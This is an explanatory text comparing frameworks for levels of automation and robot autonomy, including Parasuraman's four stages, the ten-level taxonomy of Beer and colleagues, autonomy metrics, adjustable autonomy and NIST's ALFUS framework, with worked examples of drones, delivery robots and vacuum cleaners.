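Parasuraman and colleagues described each stage as running from low to high automation, but they gave detailed steps only for decisions. Save worked on a European air traffic project that added steps for the other stages by combining theory with an analysis of 26 automated functions in aircraft and on the ground. The resulting table has five levels for acquisition, five for analysis, six for decisions and eight for actions, all above a fully manual starting point. Kaber himself later doubted that models of this kind describe what operators do in complex systems, and Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree.

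### Choosing a degree

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics faulted the 1978 levels for giving designers no guidance, which Sheridan and Verplank had never meant them to do. Parasuraman and colleagues did intend to give guidance. They offered "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far, in a procedure that a designer can repeat until the result is acceptable:

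1. Decide which of the four stages to automate.
2. Choose a provisional degree of automation for each of them.
3. Check what that degree would do to the people using the system. The criteria are their mental workload, their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), their complacency and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Change the degree if the effects are bad.
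4. Check the revised degree against other criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. Change it again if necessary.

The human effects come first because the researchers argue that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. A designer who looked only at reliability might automate a decision that the machine gets right 99 times in 100, without considering whether the operator would still be alert enough to catch the one error.

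Save's examples show why the highest degree of automation may not be the best. Air traffic controllers use software that predicts whether aircraft will come too close together. Some versions check for a conflict only when the controller asks, for example before clearing an aircraft to climb. Others raise an alert whenever they predict a conflict, which is a higher degree of automation at the analysis stage. Validation studies found the automatic alerts more helpful in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the predictions were less accurate and the alerts were too often a nuisance, so the version that checked only on request was the better compromise.

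He found something similar at the decision stage, in software that helps controllers space out arriving aircraft. One version showed only that an aircraft needed to gain at least two minutes or lose at least six. A more directive version specified the aircraft's speed and when to start its descent. The directive version could in principle have produced a more orderly queue, but terrain and local restrictions often made its instructions impractical, and a controller who didn't follow them had to ignore the software altogether. The controllers preferred the vaguer advice because they could follow it in several ways, such as slowing an aircraft down or bringing it down early in steps.

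Parasuraman and colleagues were cautious about highly automated decisions when a mistake would have serious consequences, but they made an exception for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond. For example, a nuclear plant can automatically lower its control rods to shut down the reactor.

Calling the procedure as a whole "objective" seems too strong. Researchers can measure workload or reliability, but the procedure has no formula for weighing a lighter workload against a loss of skill, so two careful designers could follow all four steps with the same data and choose different degrees of automation.

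### A collision warning and an automatic escape

An airliner's traffic collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and works out whether any of them is a threat. Its mildest response is a warning, which leaves the crew to decide what to do. If the danger is greater, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb. Traditionally, the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, guided by the instruments. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot, if already engaged, flies the manoeuvre itself.

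| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Endsley and Kaber | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Level 1 | Between levels 1 and 2 | High for acquisition and analysis, low for decision and action |
| Advisory flown by the pilot | Level 4 | No matching level | High for acquisition, analysis and decision, low for action |
| Advisory flown by the autopilot | Between levels 6 and 7 | Level 9 | High for all four |

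The warning alone is at level 1 of the 1978 scale, the same level as having no equipment, because it proposes no action, even though it may save the aircraft. In Endsley and Kaber's terms, the crew and the computer both monitor while the crew does everything else, but none of their ten levels has quite that combination. The four-stage model easily describes the warning as automation of the first two stages.

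Airline crews must normally obey an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so an advisory that the pilot flies has more authority than a level 4 suggestion, although in both cases the computer proposes one action and a person performs it. Save therefore classes it as automatic decision making, with the computer generating and selecting the manoeuvre and the human implementing it. Endsley and Kaber have no equivalent, because at every level of their scale where the computer selects alone, it also implements the action.

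When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the arrangement matches Endsley and Kaber's level 9 exactly, but it fits less clearly on the 1978 scale, which has no level for a person who can interrupt an action already under way. At level 6, the computer allows time for a veto before acting, but here the autopilot starts at once. At level 7, the crew learn of the action afterwards, but here they hear the advisory as the manoeuvre begins and can disconnect the autopilot at any point during it.

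In Save's table, Airbus's change leaves decision selection at the fourth of six levels, because the same system computes the same advisory, but raises action implementation from the second of eight levels to the sixth. Save uses this result to correct the claim that the pilot is "no longer in the loop". The crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre, talk to air traffic control and take the necessary steps when the danger has passed.

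### The fit with sense, plan and act

Three of the four stages have an obvious counterpart in the sense-plan-act cycle. Information acquisition corresponds to sensing, decision selection to planning and action implementation to acting. Information analysis falls between sensing and planning.

For the drone flying towards a tree, taking the camera image is acquisition, and working out that it will hit the trunk in two seconds is analysis. Tong and colleagues end sensing later than Gammelli and colleagues do, so raters could disagree about a drone that only displayed a two-second countdown and left the pilot to steer. One could say that it only senses, and another that it also does part of the planning. Both would call it automated analysis under the four-stage model.

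Endsley and Kaber's functions have the opposite problem, because planning covers both generating and selecting options. If we merge those two columns, and write "both" wherever human and computer each do some of the planning, the ten levels shrink to seven. Levels 5 to 8 become identical, because in each of them both monitor, both plan and the computer acts. A computer that helps list options for a human to choose from gets the same description as one that chooses from a list the human has added to.

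The "act" step in sense, plan and act corresponds only loosely to action implementation in the four-stage model. The *Handbook of Automation* (2009) treats robots as a subcategory of automation, but Beer and colleagues disagree because robots move about, handle objects and interact socially. A robot usually has to keep sensing while it acts, unlike a photocopier, which can staple pages without examining its surroundings. When SUPERMAN removed a nut, the operator had already made the decision, so the four-stage model would class the whole routine as action implementation. But during that routine, the computer measured the resistance, chose whether to try again and moved the arm, which is itself a small sense-plan-act cycle.

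## Ten levels of robot autonomy built on sense, plan and act

Robots move through their surroundings and change them, so Beer and colleagues thought a scale for robots should take more account of the task and the environment than models of automation did. They also found that earlier frameworks for human-robot interaction left the levels between teleoperation and full autonomy largely undefined. They drafted a taxonomy of ten levels in their 2012 report and revised it in the 2014 paper. Each level has an allocation profile, which lists who senses, plans and acts, with H for the human, R for the robot and H/R for both. The table follows the 2014 order.

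| Level | Sense | Plan | Act | How human and robot divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | H | H | H | The human does everything |
| 2. Teleoperation | H/R | H | H/R | The human controls the robot and can prompt it to help with part of an action |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | H/R | H | H/R | The human controls the robot, but it steps in when it detects a problem |
| 4. Batch processing | H/R | H | R | The human sets the goals and plans, and the robot carries them out |
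| 5. Decision support | H/R | H/R | R | Both produce plans, the human chooses one and the robot carries it out |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | H/R | H/R | R | The robot does the task, and the human may give it a new goal or plan if it has difficulty |
| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | H/R | H/R | R | The robot does the task, and asks the human for a new goal or plan if it has difficulty |
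| 8. Executive control | R | H/R | R | The human gives an abstract goal, and the robot does the rest |
| 9. Supervisory control | H/R | R | R | The robot does the task while the human monitors it continuously and can override it |
| 10. Full autonomy | R | R | R | The robot does everything without human intervention |

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to fetch a mug from the kitchen. At level 1, its user watches a video feed, drives it there and moves every joint of the arm. At level 2, the user can press a button to make the gripper close by itself. At level 3, the robot also steers away if the user is about to drive it into a chair. At level 4, the user specifies the route and the grasp in advance, and the robot carries them out.

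At level 5, the robot suggests routes of its own but waits for the user to choose one. At levels 6 and 7, it sets off without waiting. If a closed door blocks its way, the user has to notice at level 6, while at level 7 the robot asks for help. At level 8, the user tells the robot to fetch the mug and leaves the room. At level 9, the user watches the robot throughout and can take over. At level 10, nobody intervenes.

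Some of the names, such as batch processing and decision support, also appear in Endsley and Kaber's scale. The 2012 report called level 1 "manual teleoperation" and level 2 "action support", whereas the 2014 paper used "teleoperation" only for level 2. In the ordinary sense of the word, a robot at level 1 is also teleoperated if its user controls it from a distance.

### From choosing the task to checking the effects

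The taxonomy is the fourth of five guidelines that Beer and colleagues wrote, as questions, for people who design or study robots.

The first asks what task the robot is to perform, since a robot vacuum, for example, can clean floors but not stairs.

The second question is which aspects of the task the robot should perform. The designer divides the task into sensing, planning and acting, and decides how much of each to give the robot. People may not want a robot to do everything it can. In a questionnaire study by Mitzner and colleagues (2011), older adults preferred a human to decide which medicine they should take, but were less concerned about a robot delivering it.

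The third question is to what extent the robot can perform those aspects. Beer and colleagues answer it by rating the robot's autonomy from low to high in sensing, planning and acting. A robot with assisted teleoperation detects obstacles and turns away from them, so it does some of the sensing and acting, but the human still plans nearly all of the route. A robot that finds its own way to a named place rates high on sensing and acting and fairly high on planning.

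The fourth question is which of the ten levels best describes the robot. Answering it loses some of the detail from the third, because a profile marks every function shared between human and robot as H/R, however it is divided. A robot that only detects obstacles within half a metre and a robot that maps the whole building while its user watches for wet floors would both have H/R under sensing.

The fifth guideline is to consider how the robot's autonomy might affect the people who work with it, especially their acceptance of the robot, trust in it, workload and situation awareness. If an operator loses track of what the robot is doing, the designer can return to the second guideline and give the operator more of the task.

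This resembles the repeated checking that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended for automation, but Beer and colleagues claim less for their framework. They call it a guide and not a method, and they do not claim that it shows which variables cause which effects. One reason is that hardly any experiments had compared several levels of robot autonomy, so much of the evidence came from automation research. A designer who follows all five guidelines will know what to measure, but may still have to build the robot at two levels to find out which works better.

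### Ten levels, seven profiles

The ten levels have only seven different profiles, because levels 2 and 3 share one and levels 5, 6 and 7 share another. The levels within each group differ in who takes the initiative or who has authority over the decision, neither of which is part of the profile.

At level 3 the robot decides when to help, a decision the human makes at level 2. The robot may turn left, for example, while the operator is pointing the joystick straight ahead. It might do no more of the driving overall than at level 2, but the operator has less control over when it drives.

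If the human stays silent, the level 5 robot waits at the kitchen door until someone chooses a route, while the level 6 robot keeps going. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has the same distinction between waiting for approval and allowing time for a veto.

At level 7 the robot is responsible for noticing when it needs help, so the human can do something else in the meantime. That is a good reason to rank level 7 above level 6, but the arrangement only works if the robot can tell when it is in difficulty. A level 7 robot that has mistaken a glass door for an open doorway will not ask for help, whereas someone watching a level 6 robot might see the door and stop it.

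The 2012 report's account of level 2 is also inconsistent. The description assigns all sensing to the human, but the profile assigns it to both the human and the robot. If the profile matched the description, it would be H, H, H/R, and the scale would have eight profiles instead of seven.

At least 19 of the 27 possible profiles therefore have no level. In all ten levels, the robot's share of the acting is at least as large as its share of the planning, so the scale excludes machines that plan an action but leave a person to carry it out, such as a surgical system that marks where the surgeon should cut. Leaving out such machines is reasonable if the aim is to classify robots, since they are closer to decision aids.

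The omissions are a bigger problem for the drone flying through the wood. If the pilot sets only the destination, the drone is at level 8. If the pilot marks each tree on the video and the software finds the way round, the profile is H, R, R, which matches no level. If the software detects the trees and sounds an alarm while the pilot steers, the profile is roughly R, H, H/R, which also matches no level. The nearest level is 9 for the first of these profiles and 3 for the second. But level 9 would suggest that the pilot could briefly look away without the drone hitting anything, which is false if the software relies on the pilot to find the trees.

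Beer and colleagues warn that the levels have blurred borders and only approximate a robot's place on a continuum. In the 2014 paper, they also caution against adding up the three functions to get a total. Suppose we gave 0 points for H, 1 for H/R and 2 for R. The drone whose pilot marks every tree would get 4 points, and so would a drone at level 5, whose pilot chooses among routes. The totals would be equal even though the first pilot has to keep watching the video throughout the flight and the second can rest between decisions.

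### Executive control and supervisory control

We can compare two profiles one function at a time instead of adding points. One profile ranks above another if the robot does at least as much of every function and more of at least one. The seven profiles form 21 pairs, and this rule orders 20 of them. The exception is executive control (R, H/R, R) and supervisory control (H/R, R, R), because the robot does more of the sensing under executive control and more of the planning under supervisory control.

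The 2012 report's version of the taxonomy put supervisory control at level 8 and executive control at level 9, and the 2014 paper reversed them.

Each order has some merit. Suppose two robots patrol a warehouse at night. A guard tells the first robot to check the loading bay, then goes to do something else. Another guard watches the second robot's video feed all night, ready to take over, but never needs to. The first robot needs less human attention, which favours the 2012 order. The second makes all its own decisions that night, while the first depended on a guard to tell it where to go, which favours the 2014 order.

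However, the argument for the 2014 order depends on how the second robot got its goal. If a person told it to patrol the warehouse, then that person contributed to its planning in the same way that the first guard contributed to the first robot's. There are two consistent ways to treat this:

- If setting a goal counts as planning, both robots have H/R for planning. Executive control is then R, H/R, R and supervisory control is H/R, H/R, R, so executive control ranks higher.
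- If setting a goal does not count as planning, both robots have R for planning. Executive control is then R, R, R and supervisory control is H/R, R, R, so executive control again ranks higher.

The 2012 order therefore seems better unless the supervised robot chooses its own goals. The second treatment also fits the definition of autonomy better, since Beer and colleagues allow goals to come from a person or the robot. But under that treatment, executive control has the same profile as full autonomy, so the scale has one fewer distinct level. The 2012 report put the H for executive control in brackets, as "(H)/R", which suggests the human was meant to have only a small part in planning.

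Supervisory control also overlaps with level 6. In both, the robot does the task while a human watches and can give it a new goal or plan. Their profiles differ because Beer and colleagues count the human's intervention as part of level 6, so planning is shared. Under supervisory control, an intervention moves the robot to another level, such as shared control or decision support, so the robot does the planning until then. If an operator changes a robot's route twice in an hour, two observers could disagree about whether it stayed at level 6 or left supervisory control twice.

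### Time alone and subtasks completed

Beer and colleagues describe two numerical measures for comparing autonomy more exactly. The first, from Yanco and Drury (2004), is the percentage of time that a robot does its task alone. The remaining time is intervention, when a human has to control the robot. A teleoperated robot has 0% autonomy. Beer and colleagues give 75% as an example for a robot that selects a medicine and hands it over but needs a human to give it directions.

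The second measure, which Beer and colleagues propose as a supplement, divides the number of subtasks the robot completes by the number needed to reach the goal. Intervention here means that a human does some of the work. A robot that serves drinks at a party interacts with guests all evening, but its autonomy is reduced only if someone helps it serve.

The two measures can disagree. For example, a hypothetical hospital delivery robot takes 40 minutes to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward and return.

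| Subtask | Minutes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Load the medicines | 1 | Pharmacist |
| Close and lock the drawer | 0.5 | Robot |
| Drive to the lift | 8 | Robot |
| Call the lift and enter it | 3 | Robot |
| Ride to the right floor and get out | 2 | Robot |
| Drive to the ward | 9 | Robot |
| Find the nurses' station and announce its arrival | 1.5 | Robot |
| Unload the medicines | 1 | Nurse |
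| Drive back to the pharmacy | 13 | Robot |
| Connect to the charger | 1 | Robot |

The robot works alone for 38 of the 40 minutes (95%) but completes only 8 of the 10 subtasks (80%). Loading takes 1 minute and the drive back takes 13, but each counts as one subtask.

Suppose a second robot has an arm and can load and unload itself in the same time, but a porter has to steer it to the ward after it leaves the lift. This robot completes 9 of the 10 subtasks (90%) but works alone for 31 of the 40 minutes (about 78%). It is therefore more autonomous than the first robot by subtasks but less autonomous by time.

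Both figures can also change even if the robot's abilities stay the same. If the first robot drove at half speed, its 30 minutes of driving would take an hour, and its autonomy by time would rise from 95% to 97%. If the hospital's engineers instead divided the drive to the ward into four subtasks, the robot would complete 11 of 13, and its autonomy by subtasks would rise from 80% to 85%.

Beer and colleagues note that the time between interventions also depends on factors such as the user's trust in the robot, the design of the controls and how quickly the user responds. A nurse who distrusts the robot may take over when it would have managed alone. The same factors affect neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can safely ignore a robot.

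A hospital might reasonably use both measures. Time shows how many staff hours the robot needs, and the list of subtasks shows where someone has to be available. The first robot needs only two minutes of help, but if no nurse is free to unload it, the medicines stay in the drawer. Neither measure accounts for how much a mistake would matter, because choosing the wrong medicine takes no longer than choosing the right one and still counts as one subtask.

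The first robot is also hard to place at a single level on the ten-level scale, because it drives under executive control but the pharmacist loads it by hand. Beer and colleagues accept in their 2014 paper that a robot may span a range of levels, so a fair description would give the range and the level of each part of the job.

### Changing level during the task

Some robots span a range of levels because their autonomy changes while they work. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this adjustable autonomy, or sometimes sliding scale autonomy. Beer and colleagues give the example of a user steering a robot through a home to find and fetch something. If the rooms are cluttered and the user's workload increases, the robot could start to avoid obstacles by itself. When the workload falls, it could return full control to the user. On their scale, the robot would move between levels 1 and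 3.

A fixed level of autonomy has to suit both the easy and the difficult parts of a task. An operator who does everything may become overloaded, and one who does very little may lose track of the situation and be unable to take over when the robot fails. Changing the level during the task could reduce both problems.

Scerbo (2001) distinguished adaptable automation, in which only the user can start a change of level, from adaptive automation, in which either the user or the system can. An adaptable system is more predictable, but users have to notice that they need help and ask for it when they are busiest. An adaptive system relieves them of this, but may change level when they don't expect it.

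Another question is what should trigger the change. Beer and colleagues list three kinds of trigger from automation research:

- an event in the environment, such as the robot entering a crowded corridor
- the operator's performance, such as a series of near collisions
- a physiological measurement that indicates the operator's workload, for which heart rate is one candidate

A crowded corridor doesn't always mean the operator needs help, since an experienced operator may have no trouble with it. Poor performance is good evidence that the operator needs help, but it appears only after something has started to go wrong. A physiological measurement might give an earlier warning, but a person's heart rate can rise for reasons unrelated to the robot.

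Maheswaran and colleagues (2004) described two further reasons for giving control to a human. In user-based adjustable autonomy, the human takes control because the problem is critical. In agent-based adjustable autonomy, the robot gives up control because it cannot do a task or is too uncertain about what to do. For example, a delivery robot might drive itself along corridors, ask for help at a blocked door, and let a pharmacist take control when it carries a dangerous drug.

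Agent-based adjustable autonomy is very similar to level 7, where the robot asks for a new goal or plan when it has difficulty. We could describe the delivery robot as level 7 all day, or as level 8 with a drop to level 5 whenever it reaches a blocked door. The first description is simpler, but the second is more useful for planning staff time because it shows when the human has nothing to do and when the robot is waiting for an answer.

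The user also has to know that the level has changed. Beer and colleagues consider this as much of a challenge as choosing the trigger. If the robot stops avoiding obstacles because the user seems relaxed, and the user doesn't notice, nobody is avoiding them for a time. The profile would assign that job to the user, who would still believe the robot was doing it.

### Classifying robots in published studies

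Researchers often use fewer levels when they classify many robots from published descriptions. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), by Romain Maure and Barbara Bruno, covers robots that help people through social interaction, for example by teaching children or encouraging patients to exercise. It reviews 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023, selected from 1,138 records.

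They recorded who decided each kind of action and who handled each kind of sensing (vision, hearing, touch and other). They did not code planning separately because deciding how the robot should act already includes it. They called a robot fully autonomous if it did all of its own sensing and deciding, non-autonomous if humans did all of it, and semi-autonomous if the robot and humans each did some.

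| Level of autonomy | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 48 | 68.6% |
| Semi-autonomous | 12 | 17.1% |
| Non-autonomous | 10 | 14.3% |

The search required the words "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", which favoured robots with some autonomy, as Maure and Bruno acknowledge, so these figures do not show how common autonomous robots are in general. But the preference for full autonomy probably isn't just a result of the search. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) analysed five years of research on human-robot interaction and also found that researchers were overwhelmingly developing autonomous assistive robots. According to Maure and Bruno, that review did not restrict its search to any level of autonomy. It used Beer, Fisk and Rogers' definition and guidelines, and found that researchers' choices did not match the guidelines. Researchers also rarely explained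 why they had chosen a particular level.

A single grade for each robot would hide the contrast between hearing and touch in the 2025 review's results, which may be one reason for grading abilities separately. In the 23 laboratory studies, the robot handled hearing in 9 and a human handled it in 2. In the 37 studies outside the laboratory, the robot handled it in 10 and a human in 8. Maure and Bruno attribute the difference partly to speech recognition, which works less well in noisy places, with children and in groups. More than half of the 70 studies used touch, mostly through tablets, and the robot system always handled it.

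19 of the 23 laboratory robots were fully autonomous, compared with 23 of the 37 studied outside the laboratory. The reviewers' test found no statistically significant association between autonomy and the place of the study, so the difference could be due to chance.

The coding rules also produce some results that differ from the ten-level scale. If a human and a robot both contributed to an ability, the reviewers assigned it to the human, because the robot depended on the human's input. If a human could take over but didn't have to, they assigned it to the robot. Levels 5 and 6 have the same allocation profile, in which the robot shares sensing and planning with a human but carries out every action itself. Under the coding rules, however, a level 5 robot could be classified as non-autonomous and a level 6 robot, for which human help is optional, as fully autonomous.

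A robot that recites a fixed script could also count as fully autonomous, because the reviewers accepted handcrafted behaviour as long as nobody had to intervene during the session. Under the 2014 definition, such a robot would rank low, like the welding arm that repeats a taught path. The review's classification was meant to identify which abilities still need an operator, and it does that well. It is less suitable for judging how much a robot can adapt, and it excludes adjustable autonomy.

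### How autonomous people think a robot is

All of these methods measure what the robot does, but people's behaviour may also depend on how autonomous they think it is. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), which Beer and colleagues describe, a robot helped participants assemble Lego, and those who saw it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. This could be a problem in a hospital, where a nurse may remain accountable for a delivery that the robot seems to be managing.

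Earlier research had measured perceived autonomy with a single question about how autonomous the system was. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) turned the definition by Beer, Fisk and Rogers into a longer questionnaire, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale. Its five parts cover sensing, planning, acting, pursuing goals and working without external control. Each part has three statements, such as "The robot is able to plan its behavior", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

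To test it, the researchers had 76 people play a game in which a remote robot collected four kinds of resources for them to spend. Each person played three times, and the robot used a different way of choosing the next resource each time:

- It offered three options and asked the participant to choose, which gave an average rating of 4.1.
- It chose one option and asked for confirmation, which gave 4.4.
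- It announced its choice without asking, which gave 4.9.

The researchers also varied the delay in communication between 0 and 10 seconds, but found no clear effect of delay on the ratings.

The evidence that people rated the third robot higher than the first was extremely strong, although the difference was less than one point on a seven-point scale. The evidence that they rated the first and second differently was much weaker. The data were only about three times as likely if those ratings differed as if they did not.

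The robot's questions were an example of performative autonomy, in which a robot acts less autonomous than it is. It asks questions that it doesn't need answered so that its human teammate stays aware of what it is doing. But when the robot asked participants to choose a resource, they did take over part of its planning. On the ten-level scale, the first robot was close to decision support and the third was close to executive control, so the participants' ratings matched the actual division of work.

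The ratings for separate parts of the questionnaire support this. Ratings for planning, acting and working without external control changed with how the robot made choices, but ratings for sensing did not, since the robot's questions did not affect what it could detect. Ratings for pursuing goals did not change either, which surprised Sousa Silva and colleagues, who suspect that their statements about goals may need revision. One statement says that the robot can set goals for itself. Beer, Fisk and Rogers's definition does not require this, so a robot that carried out every order perfectly could lose points for being unable to set its own goals.

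The 15 answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93). That makes an average score more dependable, but it does not show that people distinguish five parts of autonomy, because someone who found the robot impressive might give high ratings throughout. Sousa Silva and colleagues describe their validation as preliminary and leave tests of the five-part structure to later work.

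## How the task and the environment change a robot's level

An autonomy rating, whether from a user's questionnaire or an engineer's inspection, applies to a robot doing a particular task in a particular place. If the task or place changes, the rating can change even though the robot stays the same.

On a flat, tidy floor, a robot vacuum cleaner detects the walls and furniture, plans a route, cleans the floor and returns to its charger, which puts it near the top of the ten-level taxonomy. If the task is to keep the floor clean all week, someone also has to empty the dustbin. If there are toys all over the floor, someone has to clear them away or free the robot when it gets stuck. The robot cannot clean stairs, although it still senses, plans and acts when it detects the drop and turns away.

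The table gives invented figures for one week.

| Task and place | Robot works | Person works | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a tidy floor every day | 315 minutes | 0 minutes | 0% |
| Clean the tidy floor and empty the dustbin | 315 minutes | 7 minutes | 2% |
| Clean a floor with toys on it and empty the dustbin | 315 minutes | 77 minutes | 20% |
| Clean the stairs | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

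Both the change to the task (the dustbin) and the change to the environment (the toys) give the person more to do. Manufacturers of automated cars deal with the same problem by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the driving system to work.

### The ALFUS framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a working group on this problem in 2003. At the first workshop, more than 20 government organisations explained their needs, which covered unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. After 17 workshops, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out what the group had and had not agreed on.

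They define autonomy much as Huang did in 2004, as an unmanned system's own ability to achieve its assigned goals through seven integrated abilities, from sensing to acting. They call these the system's "root autonomous capabilities". The group had not decided whether to add learning and building a model of the world.

The group originally called its subject "levels of autonomy" but renamed it contextual autonomous capability. This describes a system along three axes:

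- human independence, or how far the system can do without people
- mission complexity, or how demanding its missions are
- environmental complexity, or how difficult its surroundings are

In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" now refers only to the first axis, independence, and the other two provide context. Huang and colleagues explain the need for context with a washing machine, which runs a wash cycle without human help but which few engineers would call highly autonomous. It can score high for independence and close to zero on the other two axes.

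### What each axis measures

The simplest metric for human independence is the share of the mission during which operators interact with the system, shown in the last column of the vacuum cleaner's table. Another is the share of the plan that people prepared beforehand. A third is the level of the instructions people give, from commands to single motors, through routes, up to whole missions. A fourth is how the system communicates. At the lowest level, people decide what it should communicate. At higher levels, it asks the operator for approval, and at the highest, it identifies the right people and negotiates with them. The group also listed the operator's workload and considered adding Sheridan's levels of automation.

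The metrics for mission complexity fall into four groups, which cover tasks, collaboration, planning and situation awareness. The task metrics include the number of subtasks and decisions and the precision required. A planning metric might be how much of the mission the system can perform without a plan made in advance. A mission can be complex even for one vehicle, for example if it has to identify a particular person in a large city.

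The solution ratio is central to environmental complexity. It is the number of choices open to the robot divided by the number that would meet its objectives. If a robot in the middle of an open field can move in eight directions, and all eight are acceptable, the ratio is 8 ÷ 8, or 1. At a junction of four roads where only one leads to the destination, it is 4 ÷ 1, or 4. If no choice would work, as for the vacuum cleaner told to clean the stairs, the environment is infinitely complex. A robot that cannot move at all has a ratio of 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

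The ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out the correct choice. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, because each has only one way to go. The group therefore added grades of difficulty, from open ground to obstacles beyond the vehicle's physical capability. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle, for example, would count as highly restrictive. Other metrics cover how fast the surroundings change and how well the system can recognise what is in them.

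A draft list of environmental factors also included soil, weather, traffic and radio interference. Even soil is hard to score, because a light vehicle that crosses clay easily may be unable to manoeuvre on it after heavy rain.

### Combining the scores

The assessor first chooses and weights the relevant metrics, then divides the mission into subtasks, down to basic skills. The assessor scores each of the smallest subtasks on each metric, then takes weighted averages of these scores to get scores for larger tasks and, finally, one score per axis for the whole mission.

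In the group's example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a position some distance from its target. This subtask scores 6 on one metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2. Its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8.

A standard weighted average would instead divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. Under the group's formula, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, even though the scale stops at 10. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. Until there were better guidelines, they allowed only weights of 0 (for an irrelevant metric) and 1, so no score could exceed 10.

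They also recognised that averaging two scores is sometimes wrong. A vehicle that perceives very little cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is, so in that case they recommended using the lower of the two scores.

The results go on a scale from 0 to 10, which the group summarised in bands.

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
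|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams work together and plan entirely in real time | Greatest change and uncertainty, smallest margin for error | Almost no human interaction |
| 7–9 | A team works together, with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex and adversarial | People set strategic goals and interact for 6–35% of the time |
| 4–6 | One vehicle does a task, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact for 36–65% of the time |
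| 1–3 | A subsystem performs a task or skill | Static and simple, with low risk | People decide, provide waypoints and interact for 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

If time is the only measure, the vacuum cleaner's human independence is about 10 on the tidy floor and 7 to 9 when there are toys on the floor.

### Two machines with the same average

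Suppose a quarry company uses a team of drones to survey an empty open pit in calm weather. The drones divide the area among themselves, combine their maps and change the plan when one runs low on battery. Now suppose a rescue team sends a small tracked robot to carry a gas sensor to a marked point inside a collapsed building. This task is much simpler, but the robot has to get through unstable rubble in the dark. In both cases, people set the overall goal and interact with the machines for 30% of the mission.

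We could score them like this:

| | Quarry drones | Rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 7 | 7 |
| Mission complexity | 9 | 4 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 8 |
| Average of the three | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average with mission complexity counted twice | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Average with environmental complexity counted twice | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The two machines get the same grade on human independence alone and on the plain average, but neither could do the other's job. A rescue team that asked suppliers for an average of at least 6 might end up with the quarry drones. Changing the weights gives the machines different grades, but the choice of weights determines which one ranks higher.

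The working group had the same difficulty with trade-offs between the axes. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 add up to 15, as do scores of 2, 5 and 8 or 7, 2 and 6. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues tried a simpler method that scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to get a level. A washing machine with 3 for independence and 0 for the other two axes would be at level 3, the same as a robot that scored 1 on every axis. That would partly defeat the purpose of having three axes. The group's general view, which seems right, was that a single number was too simple to convey a system's autonomy.

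### Problems the working group left open

Huang and colleagues left some questions open, including what a level should be relative to. An ant and a fully autonomous vehicle both do without human operators, so both might get the highest score for human independence. The group leaned towards comparing machines within categories, such as ground vehicles or urban robots, but did not settle how narrow the categories should be. It was unclear, for example, whether fixed-wing and rotor drones belong together.

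A vehicle's size also affects which environments it can handle. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, but the small one can cross a bridge too narrow for the large one, so neither is better at handling environments in general. The score for environmental complexity therefore depends partly on the vehicle, even though the axis is supposed to describe the surroundings.

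The axes also overlap. A wall is part of the environment, but getting past it may be part of the mission, so two assessors could count it on different axes. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate. Members disagreed about whether a mission's complexity changes when a person does some of it. Some argued that it does because people and machines break a task down differently, while others argued that the mission's requirements are the same whoever does it.

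A longer arm or a sharper camera lets a robot do more, so the group discussed adding a fourth axis for hardware.

Some of the scales were also unfinished. The group graded workload as "low", "medium" or "high" but had no agreed way to tell the grades apart. It considered counting an operator's mouse clicks or measuring how long the operator could look away from the screen. The group had no clear way to assign one level to a machine with many missions. Averaging over all of them might mean breaking down every mission in every environment, which would take an enormous amount of work.

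The 2007 version of ALFUS is more convincing as a checklist for describing a job than as a way to measure a robot's autonomy. A buyer who specifies the mission, the environment and the acceptable amount of human help can rule out many unsuitable robots, even without a reliable score for any of them.

### The US Air Force's levels

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a scale for drones in 2002, before the ALFUS group first met. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, describe it as a ladder on which each level adds abilities to the one below:

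| Level | What the drone can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fly under a person's radio control |
| 1 | Carry out a mission that people planned in advance |
| 2 | Switch between several prepared plans to suit the situation |
| 3–5 | Cope with faults and unexpected events on its own |
| 6–9 | Coordinate and cooperate with other drones |

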